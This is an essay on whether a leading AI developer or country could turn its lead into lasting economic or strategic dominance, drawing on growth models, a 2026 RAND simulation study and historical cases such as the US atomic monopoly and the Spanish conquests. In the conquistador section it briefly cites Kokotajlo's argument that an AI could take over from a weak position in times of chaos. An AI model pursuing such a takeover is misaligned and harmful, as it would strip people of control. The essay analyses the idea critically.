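A leader could make its advantage last by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Suppose a country has 90% of world output when it becomes practical to collect the rest, and takes 90% of that energy. Its share of the economy hasn't risen, but its rivals can no longer catch up just by learning to use the same technology, because they have a tenth of the energy. Davidson thinks the country might take even more than its share if whoever arrives first can keep others out, but he doesn't try to settle that. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, but it would be hard to enforce against a country with 90% of world output.

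Davidson also asks whether a company could outgrow the world, which he considers unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's factories, machines and other physical capital, which he values at about $400 trillion. If it bought $1 trillion of equipment that could copy itself, nine doublings would give it $512 trillion. If it had nine months before a rival matched its AI, the equipment would have to double every month. He expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AI reached human level, so the company would need nine years. He later added that its AI might be far beyond human level by then, which made the plan seem more feasible to him. The company would still have to persuade its government not to intervene while it built enough industry to arm a great power.

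### A model of two rival blocs

Davidson's equation combines everything into one number, output. In his 2026 RAND study, Sytsma separates the sources of growth to ask which of them would make a lead self-reinforcing. His model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in technology (how good a bloc's AI is), deployment (how much of the economy's work that AI does), and hardware (the computing equipment available to run it).

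Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of zero means that the blocs are equal, 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has a hundred times as much. With x, z and h for the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware, and y for the resulting gap in income, the equations are:

| Gap | How much it changes per year |
|---|---|
| Technology (x) | φ + λx·x + β·(the smaller of z and h) |
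| Deployment (z) | ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h, if z is larger than h) |
| Hardware (h) | ψ + μ·y + λh·h |

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which fades after a few months or years. Each λ describes how a gap affects its own growth. A negative λ means the gap tends to close as followers copy and catch up, and with a λ of −0.14 it halves in about five years. A positive λx means better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster, which is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion.

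The other terms describe how the gaps affect one another. Developers learn from seeing their AI in use (β), and better AI gets used more widely (ρ). A richer bloc can spend more on hardware (μ), and a bloc that wants to use more AI than its hardware can run has to slow down (τ). The income gap depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines.

The model shows whether the gaps will close or grow once the head start is over. When hardware is plentiful, they close only if both of these conditions hold:

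λx + λz < 0 and λx × λz > β × ρ

The first condition is that, taken together, the gaps in technology and deployment tend to shrink. The second is that this tendency is stronger than the loop in which wider use improves the technology and better technology leads to wider use. Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so that each gap would halve in about three and a half years if nothing else affected it. Their product is 0.04. The blocs converge if β and ρ are both 0.1, because their product is then only 0.01. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, and the leader keeps pulling away even though followers constantly copy its technology.

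Scarce hardware limits how fast the leader can spread its AI. But the leader can spend its extra income on chips and data centres, use them to run more AI, learn from running it, and earn more. If this loop is strong enough, the gaps between leader and follower can keep growing despite the shortage.

Sytsma says a leader has a decisive economic advantage when the gaps reinforce themselves like this and the follower cannot realistically restore the balance in time. A leader can have this advantage while only slightly richer, because the definition depends on the direction of the gap rather than its size. The term does not imply political or military control, and Sytsma leaves open whether an economic lead would turn into either.

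### What happened in 4,000 simulations

Nobody knows the values of most of these terms, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, simulating twenty years each time. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and let investment respond to productivity either quickly or slowly.

The two blocs converged in about 20% of the runs. Between 39% and 62% of the runs reached a hundredfold income gap within the twenty years, depending on the head start and the speed of investment. A leader starting from equal incomes would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to get that far ahead.

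A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but barely affected how many runs converged, because neither of the two conditions for convergence depends on the head start. If the model is right, a two-year lead can fade while a three-month lead becomes permanent, depending on the feedback.

In the remaining 28% or so of runs, the leader had a decisive economic advantage by Sytsma's definition but hadn't reached the hundredfold gap. After twenty years, these leaders were on average only about 30% richer than their followers. That gap would keep widening, but few people would call it dominance, and a lot outside the model could change in twenty years.

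Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% included an intelligence explosion. In 80 of the 82 that did not, the leader stayed ahead by investing its income in hardware. In the other two, it relied on the loop between deployment and learning.

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could prevent a hundredfold gap if it acted once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest policy he tried, "full-stack denial", included restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains. It worked in 92.8% of the cases without an intelligence explosion but only 11.5% of the cases with one. The strongest version of a milder policy, keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, worked in 19.3% and 0.8% of those cases, respectively. Acting earlier helped, and if the follower started soon enough, strong denial prevented the gap in about a quarter of the cases with an intelligence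 explosion. But a country with a fifth of its rival's income could enforce such restrictions only if it or its allies controlled something the leader couldn't replace, such as ASML's chipmaking machines.

### How much depends on the chosen ranges

As Sytsma says, these percentages are not forecasts. They depend heavily on λx, the term for an intelligence explosion, which he drew from a range of −0.30 to 0.50 with every value equally likely. About 62% of that range is above zero, so roughly 2,500 of the 4,000 runs assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. The gaps were certain to grow in all of those runs, because λz is always negative in the model and the second condition can't hold when λx is positive.

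A hundredfold gap appeared in 1,942 of those 2,500 runs (about 78%), but in only 82 of the other 1,500 (about 5%). Someone who accepted both rates and thought an intelligence explosion had a one-in-five chance would expect a hundredfold gap about 20% of the time, compared with 51% across all of Sytsma's runs.

The explosion runs also diverge quickly. With λx at 0.25, the middle of the positive range, the technology gap doubles every 2.8 years even without the other terms. The gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so doubling the gap squares the ratio. A leader that starts with AI twice as good would have AI four times as good after 2.8 years, 16 times as good after 5.5 years, and 256 times as good after about eight.

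Sytsma's estimate for the top of the range doesn't seem to justify this. He starts from the finding that software progress in AI has recently been equivalent to doubling the available computing power every six months. He supposes that automated research would make this progress about four times as fast, that half of it matters for the quality of a bloc's technology, and that a quarter of the extra speed stays with the leader despite copying. The leader would then gain about 0.5 a year on the logarithmic scale, so its technology would improve by about 70% a year relative to the follower's. But this is a steady rate, and the term λx multiplies it by the size of the gap, x. Once the leader's technology is more than about 2.7 times as good as the follower's, the leader pulls away faster in the model than the estimate supports.

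The results for denial depend on a similar choice. The strongest version of the policy lowers λx by 0.06, so it can turn negative the roughly 12% of positive values in the range that are below 0.06. It succeeded in 11.5% of the explosion cases. A policy twice as strong would probably have succeeded about twice as often. The 92.8% success rate in the other cases comes from only about eighty runs.

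The model also leaves out most of the forces that people who expect institutions to adapt rely on. No legislature breaks up or taxes the leading company, and followers don't form alliances or pool their research. A follower that is far behind has more to copy, but copying doesn't get easier as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if it did, divergence would be less common, and an endless gap would become a very large but finite one. His two blocs also don't explicitly trade goods and services, so the robots in Davidson's German factories could affect the result only through the choice of λx and λz.

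The conditions for convergence are more useful than the percentages. They suggest tracking how quickly rivals copy a new model, how much developers learn from their users, and what share of income developers spend on hardware, as well as who currently has the best AI. The simulations also support acting early, although a real government would have to act before it knew whether the lead would last.

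### A second Great Divergence?

The Great Divergence was the period when industrialising countries pulled ahead of the rest of the world. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the US government's Council of Economic Advisers asks whether today's AI should lead us to expect a second one. The Council doesn't give a firm answer, and it points out that for the last 25 years many developing countries have grown faster than the richest ones.

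The Council limits its analysis to AI that can do some human work but not all of it, and largely leaves out artificial general intelligence. It lists estimates of how much such AI might raise output over ten years, from about 1%, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to as much as 45%, by Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues. For comparison, it cites an estimate that the information technology revolution raised American output by about 14%. It also mentions a model by Hanson in which machines can do everything people do and the economy grows by 45% every year.

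Even the highest of the ten-year estimates, a 45% gain, is far too low to support the arguments above. It would add less than 4 percentage points a year to growth, compared with the 26 needed for a hundredfold gap in twenty years. If the United States gained the full 45% and no other country gained anything, its share of world output would rise from about 25% to 33%, well short of half. The economic case for a dominant first developer therefore depends on AI that can replace nearly all human labour, as both Davidson and Sytsma assume.

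The Council thinks the lowest estimates already look wrong, because AI-related investment added to output at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. But building a data centre counts towards output even if nobody later uses it productively, and the Council notes that the figure excludes productivity gains. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that AI's effect on overall productivity growth has been small so far.

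In its paper, the Council of Economic Advisers, which works for the president, praises his efforts to secure "American AI dominance". One method it describes is exporting American technology, which may earn a lot of money and make other countries depend on American suppliers. But Davidson thinks a country would have to do nearly the opposite to outgrow the world. Every exported system gives foreign firms something to use and perhaps copy. The council also describes Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan and Qatar. This looks more like the trading bloc Davidson had in mind, although its members would have to agree to keep their best technology from everyone else.

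A country can also lose much of its share of the world economy without coming under anyone's control. According to the Council, the European Union produced 27% of world output in 1980 and 14% in 2025. Its members are still rich and make their own laws.

### Catching up after AI

Poorer countries have more to fear from a widening gap, even if no single country comes to dominate. According to Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026), the White House paper's main purpose is to document the divide between wealthy countries that can afford to invest in AI and developing countries that may fall behind. By rough estimates, income per person in Britain was five times Mali's in 1800 and is twenty-five times Mali's today. The Industrial Revolution reached Mali slowly and incompletely.

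AI could widen this gap even if poor countries follow exactly the same path as rich ones, only later. If rich economies grow at 2% a year, a country ten years behind has an income about 18% lower than theirs. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh have modelled a fully automated economy that grows at about 18% a year. At that rate, the same ten-year delay would leave a country's income about 80% lower.

Poor countries will probably automate later than rich ones. A machine that costs $20,000 a year to run saves money when it replaces a worker who earns $40,000, but not one who earns $3,000. Poor countries also pay higher interest on loans, have less reliable electricity, and do more of their work in farming and mining, which AI will probably automate later than office work. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found that new technologies now reach poor countries sooner than they used to,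 but that the gap in how intensively people use them has grown. For example, people in Benin can use a chatbot as soon as it comes out, long before the country has automated factories.

Poor countries could close the gap if growth at the frontier slowed again, or if AI helped them adopt technology faster. A firm in Nigeria that can't find enough chemical engineers might be able to run its plant with advice from an AI system. Rich countries might also regulate AI more heavily and so delay their own automation, though competition between them makes this less likely.

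The usual way for poor countries to catch up may no longer work. South Korea and China started by making simple goods with cheap labour, then invested the profits in better machines and more skilled work. If robots in rich countries can make clothes and toys for less than workers in Ethiopia can, Ethiopia will struggle to earn the money for its own robots. The Council of Economic Advisers cites a study by Cristian Alonso and colleagues in which rich and poor countries diverge if AI mostly replaces unskilled workers, who are most of the workforce in poor countries.

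## Did earlier technological leads turn into domination?

Arguments about a dominant first developer mostly concern machines that nobody has built yet. But countries have held large technological leads before, and historians know roughly how those countries used them. The table compares five cases on four questions.

| Lead | How large was it? | How long did it last? | What ended it? | Did the leader use it? |
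|---|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic bomb, 1945 | No other state had one | 4 years | A Soviet bomb | Against Japan, but not to conquer anyone afterwards |
| Spain in Mexico and Peru, from 1519 | Steel, horses, guns and ocean-going ships against none of these | Decades or more | Conquest came first in most places | Yes, at once |
| Portugal in the Indian Ocean, from 1498 | Better guns on ships, little advantage on land | About a century | Dutch and English ships | Yes, to take ports and tax trade |
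| British industry, from about 1760 | Almost a quarter of the world's manufacturing at its peak | About a century | Copying by larger countries | Against weaker states, not against its main rivals |
| HMS *Dreadnought*, 1906 | One ship, stronger than any other | Less than 3 years | German and American ships of the same type | No |

None of these leaders ruled the world. Spain got furthest, destroying the two largest states in the Americas and ruling most of their people for almost three centuries. The United States deserves the closest look because it had a monopoly on its new weapon, knew how destructive the weapon was, and later opened many of its records.

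### An arsenal of nine bombs

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. In the four years between, only the United States could destroy a city with a single bomb. But it had very few bombs, according to the official figures in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993).

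| Year | Bombs in stock | Bombs built that year | Total explosive power (megatons) | NRDC's count of bombs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4.19 | 235 |

The last column is from the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* by the NRDC, an American environmental group. Each of its counts falls between the official figures for that year and the next, so much of the difference may come from counting at different times of year. By either count, the arsenal was small until 1948. Its official total yield in 1948 was 1.25 megatons, about that of one large hydrogen bomb.

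The bombs were also hard to deliver. According to David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), through 1948 the air force had only about thirty bombers that could carry them, all based in New Mexico. A team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one bomb. By early 1950, after the monopoly had ended, the air force had more than 200 suitable bombers. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, who had just taken over the bomber force, ordered his crews to practise an attack on Dayton, Ohio. By his own account, not one aircraft finished the mission as planned.

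Hardly anyone in the American government knew how few atomic bombs the country had. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that in early 1946 one group of military planners assumed they could use 196 bombs, when the country had about seven. LeMay complained that the air force couldn't plan properly because the numbers were secret. Even President Truman had no clear idea of the total in 1946, and he was visibly shocked when he learned it in 1947.

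In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated the effects of the air force's war plan, which called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They expected about 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40% of Soviet industry. They did not expect the Soviet government to surrender, and they thought the Soviet army could still advance into western Europe. So even a successful attack with most of the 1949 arsenal would probably have fallen well short of a decisive strategic advantage. It would have started a long war that the United States might eventually have won.

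### Threats and calls for war

Some American leaders hoped to benefit from the bomb without dropping it. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, expected it to make the Soviet Union more cooperative in postwar negotiations. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he turned to international control of atomic energy after finding that the bomb wasn't helping him. Stalin told his diplomats to show no fear. In 1948 communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though these aircraft couldn't carry atomic bombs. It supplied the city by air for almost a year, until Stalin lifted the blockade.

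The monopoly may have made Stalin more careful, since he never tried to shoot down the supply planes. But it didn't let the United States dictate what happened in eastern Europe, or in China, where the communists won the civil war in 1949.

Several people wanted to go further. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project to build the bomb, wrote in January 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy the capacity of any country outside its alliances to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy. Winston Churchill, then out of office, said in 1948 that the Western powers should press the Soviet Union for a settlement while it still had no bomb.

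The idea of preventive war got more attention after the Soviet test. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), that American officials took it more seriously in the early 1950s than people had assumed. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace. A few days later General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. The government disowned Matthews's speech, and the air force suspended Anderson. Truman then said on the radio that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators".

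A preventive attack on the Soviet Union would have been safest before its first atomic test in August 1949, but the loudest calls for one came after that. This timing is odd if leaders were calculating how to use their advantage. Many officials had assumed there was no hurry.

### The Baruch Plan

The American government also offered to give up its lead. Early in 1946, Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal led a committee on how to control atomic energy. Its technical advisers, guided by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspections alone would never be enough. They proposed a United Nations agency that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could be used to make bombs. The agency would spread these plants among several countries, so that no single country would have them all if the agreement broke down. The United States would hand over its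 bombs, materials and plants in stages.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, but Baruch changed it first. He wanted to remove the Security Council veto on atomic matters so that the Soviet Union couldn't block punishment of a country that cheated. That punishment could include an atomic attack. He also wanted the first step to be a survey of the Soviet Union's uranium and other resources, while the Americans would give up little until later.

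Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, which were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Baruch was asking it to disclose both before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko made a counter-proposal. All states would ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had any bombs, so it would have given up its entire advantage in exchange for promises it couldn't check. Historians believe the Soviet government made the offer mainly for propaganda. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which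 amounted to a rejection.

Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Inspectors who could see enough to reassure the Americans would have learned secrets that the Soviet government considered essential to its survival. Many American officials didn't want an agreement either, because they thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe and expected to stay ahead for years. By the middle of 1946, Truman's administration had given up hope of a deal and was also negotiating for show. Neither country slowed its weapons programme during the talks.

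Baruch made things worse by insisting on removing the veto, which hardly mattered because other countries could go to war with a country that broke the treaty whatever happened in the Security Council. The plan also relied on a speculative method of treating uranium and plutonium so that they could fuel a reactor but not a bomb, which never worked as hoped.

The Baruch Plan is evidence against simple versions of both claims, that institutions will adapt and that first developers will dominate. Within a year of Hiroshima, governments were seriously discussing an international agency more powerful than any that existed, so they lacked neither imagination nor speed. The plan failed because the United States offered terms that would have preserved its lead until a late stage, and the Soviet Union refused them because it expected to have its own bomb soon.

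### How the Soviet Union caught up

In September 1944 the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant told the secretary of war that other countries could catch up with the United States on the atomic bomb within four years. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, expected it to take much longer, and in 1948 he compared Soviet industry with an oxcart and American industry with a car. In July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

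Spies helped the Soviet Union build its atomic bomb. They sent back about 10,000 typed pages, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022). In 1943 Soviet scientists learned that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb, which spared them the far more expensive work of separating out the rare form of uranium that explodes. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American laboratory in Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and their first bomb was close to a copy of it.

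Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Without it, the American monopoly might have lasted until 1950 or 1951, when the United States had 299 and then 438 bombs. So the spying may have mattered more than the time saved suggests, because it helped end the monopoly just as the arsenal was becoming large.

Other information reached the Soviet Union without any spying. Before 1945, a government that tried to build a bomb risked spending a fortune on something that might prove impossible or take twenty years. Hiroshima removed that doubt, and Stalin immediately expanded his programme. Six days after Hiroshima, the Americans published the Smyth Report, an account of how they had made the bomb. They meant it to mark the boundary between what scientists could discuss and what they had to keep secret. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000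 copies. Somebody also compared the first two editions and noticed that the second left out a sentence about a fault that could shut down a reactor, so the attempt to hide the problem drew attention to it.

The Americans and British tried to keep materials from the Soviet Union as well. By the end of the war they controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore. But low-grade ore is common, and the Soviet army found enough uranium in Germany for the Soviets to start their first plutonium reactor about a year sooner than they otherwise would have.

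Ord's dates for three weapons show how many years each of the other early nuclear powers was behind the United States.

| Weapon | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 1945 | 4 years | 7 years | 15 years | 19 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | 1952 | 1 year | 5 years | 16 years | 15 years |
| Long-range missile | 1959 | 1 year | 9 years | 26 years | 12 years |

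The Soviet Union tested its first full hydrogen bomb in 1955, so three years is the better figure for the American lead in hydrogen bombs. The Soviet Union arguably came first in long-range missiles, with a successful flight in August 1957, while Britain bought its missiles from the United States. The leader's advantage over its nearest rival shrank or vanished from one weapon to the next, but its advantage over other countries stayed large, partly because they were trying less hard.

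Kokotajlo used the same history to support the opposite point, noting that the Soviet Union had spies inside the American project and still needed four more years. The point is fair, since even excellent spying left a gap long enough to be dangerous if the leader had been ready to use it.

### Why the monopoly did not become domination

One explanation for why the United States did not turn its nuclear monopoly into domination is that it had too few bombs. In 1946, its nine bombs and few dozen aircraft could not have defeated the Soviet Union, which had survived the loss of more than twenty million people. But the shortage was partly a choice. The United States had spent about $1.8 billion on the bomb in the last three years of the war, yet it built only four bombs in 1947. Reactors had started to wear out and many scientists had gone home, but a government intent on ruling the world would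 presumably have fixed those problems sooner.

Mistaken forecasts of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb may explain why the American nuclear monopoly didn't turn into domination. Officials who believed they had ten years saw little reason to rush, and most didn't know how few bombs the United States had. As a result, they treated the monopoly as a source of strength but did little to build up the arsenal.

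The other explanation is that American leaders weren't willing. Many of them thought a surprise attack was wrong, and Truman doubted that the public would accept one. They also expected an attack to go badly, because the Soviet army could have overrun western Europe in response. NSC-68, a secret policy paper from April 1950, gave both reasons for rejecting preventive war.

Later events help us compare the explanations. By 1953 the United States had 1,169 bombs, and its leaders knew that the Soviet Union had perhaps a hundred. They had plenty of weapons and no longer misjudged their rival so badly, but they still didn't attack, which suggests that unwillingness mattered a great deal. The comparison isn't clean, though, because by then the Soviet Union could have dropped atomic bombs on London or Paris. We can't tell what Truman would have done with a thousand bombs in 1947, and a different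 president might have decided differently. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is a single observation, in which one large shock could have changed the result. They recommend learning from how people made decisions rather than from how it ended.

### A few hundred Spaniards

The Spanish conquests look very different. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in August 1521. In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who ruled perhaps ten million people. A year later Pizarro held the Inca capital.

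In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that a small force can occasionally conquer a huge region in a few years, even if its technology is only moderately better, it knows little about the place, and its members are fighting each other. (Cortés had to defeat a Spanish army sent to arrest him.) Kokotajlo thought an AI might similarly take over from a weak starting position.

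Readers objected that Kokotajlo had underestimated disease. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and killed more than half of his men. Smallpox then killed a large part of the city's population, including the new emperor, and left the survivors weak when Cortés returned. An epidemic, perhaps also smallpox, had probably killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac a few years before Pizarro arrived. Two of his sons then fought a civil war, which one of them, Atahualpa, had only just won when Pizarro came. Kokotajlo accepted the point and said that his conclusion applied at least in times of chaos and disruption.

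Historians also object that the Spaniards did not do most of the fighting. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall describes how much they depended on local people who had their own reasons to fight. The city-state of Tlaxcala had resisted the Aztecs for generations, and it fought Cortés too before joining him. By the final siege, there were about 900 Spaniards and at least fifty times as many local soldiers on their side. Tlaxcalans could reasonably have described the war as their own victory, won with foreign help.

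The technology still mattered. The military historian John Guilmartin argued in 1991 that steel swords, armour and horses let small groups of Spaniards in Peru beat far larger forces in open country. The technology also made an alliance with so few foreigners worth having, but Cortés would probably have died in 1520 without his allies.

Where conquest took longer, the Spaniards' technological lead shrank. By 1536 Inca rebels were riding captured horses and trying out captured guns, and they held a small state in the mountains until 1572. The Mapuche of southern Chile had no emperor for the Spaniards to capture, and they had time to adapt. They learned to fight on horseback, killed two Spanish governors, and stayed independent until the 1880s.

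Portuguese ships under Vasco da Gama reached India in 1498. Under the governor Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese took Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515. Their ships carried heavier guns than most others in the Indian Ocean, and the Portuguese concentrated on a few ports that controlled trade. Disease can't explain their success, because people in Asia had lived with the same infections for centuries.

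The Portuguese controlled much less than the Spaniards did. Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513, so spices kept reaching Egypt through the Red Sea, and Chinese ships beat Portuguese ones in 1521 and 1522. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the political scientist Jason Sharman argues that the Portuguese survived in Asia by deferring to the great land empires, whose rulers cared little about the sea. Persia took back Hormuz in 1622 with the help of English ships, and the Dutch took Malacca in 1641. Portugal used its lead fully and gained a profitable network of ports.

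### Britain's industrial lead

Britain's lead in industry grew slowly. Broadberry finds in *British Economic Growth and Development* that income per person rose by only 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870, slightly more than doubling over the period. Britain stood out from other countries because its economy so rarely shrank.

Davidson cites an eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output in his Forethought essay, which looks too high for the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated Britain's share at 1.1% in 1500, 2.9% in 1700 and 9.0% in 1870. The share rose about eightfold from 1500, more than two centuries before the Industrial Revolution, but only about threefold from 1700.

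If American output grew relative to everyone else's as much as British output did from 1700 to 1870, the American share would rise from 25% to about 52%, barely over the 50% threshold in Davidson's argument. Paul Bairoch estimates that Britain's share of manufacturing rose much more than its share of total output, from about 2% in 1750 to 23% in 1880. Someone who thinks AI will transform the whole economy, rather than one part of it, might prefer the manufacturing comparison. But Britain's own share of world output never came near half.

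Britain tried to keep its technology at home by banning the export of machines and, until 1824, the emigration of skilled workers. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for America in 1789 and helped to build a spinning mill in Rhode Island from memory. By the late nineteenth century many countries were industrializing as Britain had, and by the early twentieth the United States had a higher income per person than Britain. Broadberry attributes much of the overtaking by the United States and Germany to workers leaving farming, which had happened earlier in Britain. Those countries' larger populations and greater land area also helped to end Britain's advantage.

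Britain used its technological lead against weaker states. In the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, it sent steam-powered gunboats up Chinese rivers and forced the emperor to open ports to British trade. By 1913 the British Empire covered nearly a quarter of the world's land. But Britain never came close to ruling France, Germany or the United States. In his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo says he thinks any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not been there to resist.

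### The ship that made its own fleet obsolete

HMS *Dreadnought*, which entered service in December 1906, had ten heavy guns, while most battleships had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. Kokotajlo lists it among the ships that made earlier fleets obsolete, meaning roughly that one new ship could defeat all the old ones together. That exaggerates *Dreadnought*'s advantage. In November 1914 the *Goeben*, a fast German-built warship of the new generation, met five older Russian battleships in the Black Sea and retreated.

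Even so, the older battleships had lost much of their value, so Britain's large lead in them counted for less, and Germany could compete in the new type almost from the beginning. Critics in Britain complained about this. Admiral John Fisher, who had pushed for *Dreadnought*, answered that other countries would soon have built such a ship anyway. He was probably right, since Japan had started a battleship designed for twelve heavy guns before Britain began *Dreadnought*, and the American Congress had approved two similar ships in March 1905.

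Germany's first battleship of this kind entered service in October 1909, less than three years after *Dreadnought*. Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal so that its larger ships could pass, which took until 1914. When war began that year, Britain had about three of the new battleships for every two of Germany's. Britain had kept its superiority by outbuilding Germany, at great expense, rather than through its head start.

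Fisher suggested more than once that Britain destroy the German fleet in a surprise attack while the British navy was stronger. King Edward VII is said to have told him he must be mad.

France launched the first ocean-going armoured battleship, *Gloire*, in November 1859, and Britain launched a larger one, *Warrior*, thirteen months later. Britain had more shipyards and more iron, so France's head start soon gave it very little advantage.

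### What slows copying

Anyone can find a famous case that supports their view, so research that compares many cases or explains the pattern helps.

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how much it disrupts the organisation adopting it. Cost is a greater obstacle when the equipment has no civilian use. Adoption can be disruptive because an army may have to retrain its officers, abolish units and change who gets promoted. When an innovation is both expensive and disruptive, few states can adopt it, so the leader keeps its advantage for longer.

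Aircraft carriers are his clearest example. Britain had the first carrier with a full flight deck, in 1918, but the American and Japanese navies learned to use carriers better. No other country has matched the American carrier fleet since 1945. That lead has lasted far longer than the monopoly on the atomic bomb, but it hasn't let the United States dominate the other great powers. The Soviet Union and later China built submarines and missiles that could sink carriers, rather than equal fleets of their own.

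Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli think that copying weapons has become harder. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they compare Germany's response to *Dreadnought* with China's attempt to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter. German shipyards already had most of the skills they needed. A modern fighter is so complex that much of the knowledge needed to build one is held by large teams, who learned it by solving thousands of problems together. A country that steals the drawings of an engine still has to find out why the first ones it builds crack. The F-22 entered service in 2005. China's J-20 followed about twelve years later, and Gilli and Gilli still considered it inferior.

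Since they wrote, China has probably built more J-20s than the United States built F-22s, so their argument supports a longer delay rather than a permanent one. It also applies best to complicated hardware. Mosaic's claim that it matched GPT-3 two years later at a tenth of the cost suggests that software can be easier to copy.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that being first matters most. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he finds that in three industrial revolutions, the country that gained most was the one that spread a general-purpose technology throughout its economy. In the late nineteenth century, German firms dominated the new chemical industry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. But the United States overtook every other country in productivity because its factories widely adopted machine tools and its colleges trained many ordinary engineers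 to use them. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. But American businesses used computers more widely, and Japan fell back.

Ding and Dafoe made a similar argument about war in *Engines of Power* (2023). Electricity changed armed forces through radios, searchlights, gun controls and eventually radar, but this took decades, and the benefits depended on a country's civilian industry. They expect AI to be more like electricity than like a single new weapon. If they are right, a laboratory that is a year ahead won't give its government a much stronger army that year. Their argument would apply less well if AI could do the work of adoption itself, since adoption has been slow mainly because people had to learn how to do it.

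Companies that create a new market have a poor record too. In *Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?* (1993), the marketing researchers Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories through old newspapers and magazines. They found that 47% of pioneers failed. Pioneers had an average market share of 10% and still led only 11% of categories. The companies that led markets early on entered an average of thirteen years after the pioneer. Only 8% of them failed, and their average share was 28%.

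Earlier studies had found that pioneers held an average market share of about 30%. But they had surveyed only surviving companies, so they missed pioneers that had failed. They had also let managers say whether their firm had been a pioneer, and successful firms liked to say they had been first. Similarly, people remember Procter & Gamble as the inventor of disposable nappies, though another company sold them decades before Pampers appeared.

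Most of the 50 categories were consumer goods, such as cameras and chewing gum. A product that improves as more people use it, or that helps design its own successor, could give the first company a better chance. The figures are still a useful starting point for someone who knows nothing else about a market. They also come from a larger and less selective sample than the stories about warships.

### When a lead was decisive

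The leads that proved decisive were over people who were very far behind. The Aztecs had no steel, horses or ocean-going ships, and Britain's gunboats fought Chinese sailing junks. Nobody in the table gained lasting control over the runner-up. Spain never ruled France, and it shared a king with Portugal for sixty years without ending up with Portugal's empire. This weakens the comparison between conquistadors and AI developers, whose closest rivals know nearly everything they know. The record is less reassuring for the many countries with no advanced AI.

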